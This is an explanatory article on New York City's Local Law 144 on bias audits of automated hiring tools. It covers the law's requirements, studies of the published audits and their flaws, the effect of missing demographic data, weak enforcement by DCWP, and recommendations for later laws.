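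## What happened when New York City made hiring audits compulsory

New York City was the first place to require yearly bias audits of commercial software. The city council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. Employers and vendors have since published more than a hundred audits, and academics and state auditors have examined the results.

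### What the law requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) covers hiring and promotion software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a simple result, such as a score or recommendation, and that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits the second condition to three situations: the employer relies on the result alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors.

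Suppose two employers use the same CV score to decide whom to interview, and both give it 40% of the weight. The law applies to the first, which gives a written test and a cover letter 30% each, but not to the second, which gives a written test the remaining 60%.

DCWP's guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the law also leaves out software that searches a bank of CVs for people to invite, because someone counts as a candidate only after applying for a specific job. Many of the searches that Barcelona's employment agency ran would therefore probably fall outside the law.

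An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. Anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool is disqualified from auditing it, as is anyone who works for the employer or the vendor or has a financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor chooses and pays the auditor, so these are second-party audits. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) doesn't approve or register auditors.

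For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. The groups are two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of sex with race or ethnicity. The earlier audit of Pymetrics had left out the combinations. The law does not require testing for bias by age or disability.

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses a *scoring rate*, the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants. This rate can miss large differences in how often an employer picks people from each group. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, women's chance of an interview is a quarter of men's.

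The employer must publish a summary on its website that gives the audit date, the data source, and each group's number of applicants, rate and impact ratio. The summary must also include the number of people whose sex or race is unknown and the date the employer began using the tool.

Employers must give candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days' notice that they will use the tool, and tell them which qualifications or characteristics it assesses. The notice has to explain how to ask for another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group that had received 368,536 applications in a year, objected that the waiting period would slow urgent hiring. Its comment is on the city's rules website, under DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. The final rule keeps the waiting period but lets an employer post one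 general notice on its careers page, so it has to wait only once. Someone who applies through a job board may never see that notice.

An employer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of use counts as a separate violation. However, the law sets no minimum impact ratio, so it would let an employer publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but a different city agency, the Commission on Human Rights, enforces the city's own anti-discrimination law.

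### Why a missing audit proves nothing

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. After checking what the students found and writing to employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (5%) had published an audit.

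The other 95% weren't necessarily breaking the law. An employer without a published audit may not use such software, or may have decided that its tool has too little influence on hiring decisions to be covered. It may also never have heard of the law, be waiting for an auditor, or have paid for an audit and kept it private. Some of these explanations are lawful and others aren't, and an outsider can't tell which applies. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and another said it used such tools, but not for jobs in New York City.

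The sample consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the figures may differ for warehouses or restaurants. Audit reports were also hard to find. Students looking for one clicked through 19 pages on average, often without success. One employer had published an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered by the law.

Some evidence suggests that employers publish mainly the good results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in these reports were below 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market would fall below it. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the audit. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8.

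An employer with a bad audit result has a reason to withhold the report. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum penalty at $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants win a discrimination case that costs the employer much more. The researchers can't prove that employers held back reports for this reason, but it would explain what they found.

### What the published audits contain

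*Auditing the Audits* (2025), by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, is the most thorough study of the audits. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union. In hundreds of hours of searching, the team found 44 reports from 31 organisations, published between July 2023 and early November 2024. These contained 116 audits, each covering one tool and type of job. Only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies had published a report.

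At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. Wright and colleagues' figure of nine in 386 counts individual ratios, not audits. A complete audit has 2 + 7 + 14 = 23 ratios. If each independently fell below 0.8 at that study's rate of 2.3%, about 42% of audits would include at least one.

All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, where the groups are smaller and chance matters more. None came from comparing men with women. In DCWP's example of an audit, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would raise it to 0.90.

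To avoid such unreliable figures, the rule lets auditors leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. But a ratio's reliability depends on the number of people in the group, not their share of the data. An employer with 100,000 applicants could leave out a group of 1,900, which is large enough for a fairly precise result. Another of DCWP's examples includes ratios for groups of four people, because four is more than 2% of the 168 applicants. In the reports that Wright and colleagues read, auditors had left out 20% of the ratios, mostly those of Indigenous groups. The employer must still publish the size and selection rate of any group left out, so readers can calculate the ratio themselves.

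The data behind the ratios varied a lot in quality. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, 16% used test data, and the rest didn't make the source clear. An auditor may use test data if there are too few real records, and DCWP has set no requirements for that data. Some auditors used a random-number function to invent applicants' scores. Random scores give every group about the same rate, whatever the tool would do with real applicants, so these audits revealed nothing about the tool. In another case, the test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

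Audits based on real records can mislead too, because an auditor may combine data from several employers and types of job. An employer can rely on the combined result if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The Pymetrics study showed that combining jobs can hide disparities within each one. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer whose website they were on. The reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington published on HireVue's tools seemed to share some identical results.

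Gerchick and colleagues also found basic errors and omissions. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible because the official formula divides each rate by the highest one. They couldn't find the type of job in 62% of the audits, or the date the employer began using the tool in 86%, even though the law requires that date.

Some companies nevertheless drew confident conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. BABL AI, the firm behind the criterion audit, reported that a tool from Eightfold had passed various standards, although the audits lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Companies can use such verdicts for audit washing, because a pass under BABL AI's framework doesn't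 mean that the tool treats groups equally.

### How much missing data could change the results

In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, these applicants were the majority. DCWP forbids auditors to infer the missing information. This is a reasonable precaution, since inferred race is often wrong, but it means that auditors leave these applicants out of their calculations.

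Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing data could move each impact ratio. Suppose a group has *n* identified members, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants are unidentified. The group's selection rate would be lowest if all *x* belonged to it and the tool rejected them, and highest if the tool selected them:

s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

Dividing both limits on a group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group gives the range for its impact ratio. For example, if the tool selected 45 of a group's 100 identified members and the highest rate is 0.50, the reported ratio is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90. With 50 unidentified applicants, the group's true selection rate could be from 45/150 = 0.30 to 95/150 = 0.63, so its true impact ratio could be from 0.60 to 1.27. At the upper end, this group would have the highest rate, and the group with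 the highest reported rate would have a ratio of only 0.50 / 0.63 = 0.79.

When the researchers applied this method to the published audits, they found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the unidentified applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If the unidentified applicants are instead split among the groups in the same proportions as the identified ones, the figure falls to 28%. The researchers also doubt that this assumption is realistic.

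The range would be narrower if employers also had to publish how many of the unidentified applicants the tool selected. They know this number, but the law doesn't require them to report it. In the same example, suppose the tool selected 20 of the 50:

| What the reader knows or assumes about the 50 | Lowest possible ratio | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| The tool selected 20 of them | 0.69 | 1.08 |
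| Ten belong to the group, but their results are unknown | 0.82 | 1.00 |

The last row applies the milder assumption to a group that makes up 20% of the identified applicants. We can rule out a ratio below 0.8 only if that assumption is right.

### How the city enforced the law

DCWP relied mainly on complaints. In June 2025 its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the city council that the agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She also said that there had been few complaints and that the agency would continue its "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

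A small number of complaints is weak evidence that employers comply. Applicants can hardly complain about software they weren't told about, and DCWP asks complainants in its guide for the tool's name and type.

Even people who knew what to report had trouble reaching the agency. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years and called enforcement "ineffective". When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's complaint line, 75% never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer instead. They work for DCI Consulting Group, which conducted the audits in about a fifth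 of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues studied.

DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the publication of results. Nobody has fully investigated these possible violations. DCWP had not followed its own written procedure for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

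Both reviews probably missed the most serious cases, because the 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits. A company that used a covered tool but published nothing could not have been among them.

### What the city has changed since

DCWP agreed to carry out 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training, technical help with reviewing audits, and checks on whether employers repeat the audits every year. Timko and Schmidt report that it refused to research why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the 17 possible violations. It said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources.

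This position may have changed under the city's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. His DCWP commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP now has more money and staff, a new research division and an early focus on algorithmic decision-making. In autumn 2026 Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

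The audit requirements seem unchanged since 2023. In August 2026, DCWP's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, mentioned no amendment to the rule. The AI rule that DCWP proposed in October would regulate customer-service chatbots, not hiring tools (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

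The city may soon need to amend the rule. The rule requires audits to compare the groups that employers must report to the EEOC, and the EEOC has just voted to end that reporting. Unless the city lists the groups itself, employers could dispute which ones an audit has to include.

### Has the law been worth it?

Before July 2023, almost everything the public knew about commercial hiring tools came from vendors, leaks and a few research projects. The law produced the first set of roughly comparable results from many employers, and made auditors test combinations of race and sex. Gerchick and colleagues could measure the effect of missing data only because employers had to publish the number of unidentified applicants. Human recruiters face no equivalent requirement, although they may be just as biased and rarely record why they rejected a CV.

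Even an applicant who finds an audit can't tell from it whether the employer's software treats people like her fairly. The figures may come from other employers, other jobs or invented people, and they may leave out her group. Employers with poor results can avoid publishing at little risk. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination in hiring or increased it.

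The law has therefore been more useful to researchers and legislators than to applicants. That benefit justifies the law as an experiment, but it is worth repeating elsewhere only if its faults are corrected. A published audit that seems to clear a tool on poor evidence may be worse for applicants than no audit, because it makes the employer's decision look better supported than it is.

### What later laws should require

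The most important of Gerchick and colleagues' ten recommendations is that employers should have to register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool. The agency would publish all audits in one place, in a standard, machine-readable format, and keep the old ones. In New York, some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so readers could no longer compare them.

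Registration alone would not solve null compliance, because an employer could still decide that its tool isn't covered and register nothing. A later law could also require employers to declare any software that scores, ranks or filters applicants, and to explain why they consider a tool exempt. The agency could then check the claimed exemptions without waiting for complaints. A simpler option would be to cover every such tool, however much weight the employer gives it.

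Other recommendations concern the audit itself. Auditors should test more characteristics, including age, disability and pregnancy, and have more access to the system. They should report results for applicants who didn't state their race or sex, explain how they combined data, and measure differences at the cut-offs employers use instead of at the median. The law should set guidelines for any overall verdict. The report should also identify who at the company reviewed the results and describe how the company decides what to change.

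The last recommendation is that the law should specify penalties and the agency should visibly enforce them. Legislators would also have to decide what should happen after a bad result. Banning every tool with an impact ratio below 0.8 would be a mistake, since that threshold is only a rough guide and a ban would give employers even more reason to avoid testing. A better rule would require an employer to investigate any gap that chance is unlikely to explain, and then either change the tool or show the agency why the job justifies using it. New York's law requires neither step, so an employer can publish the same poor result every year.
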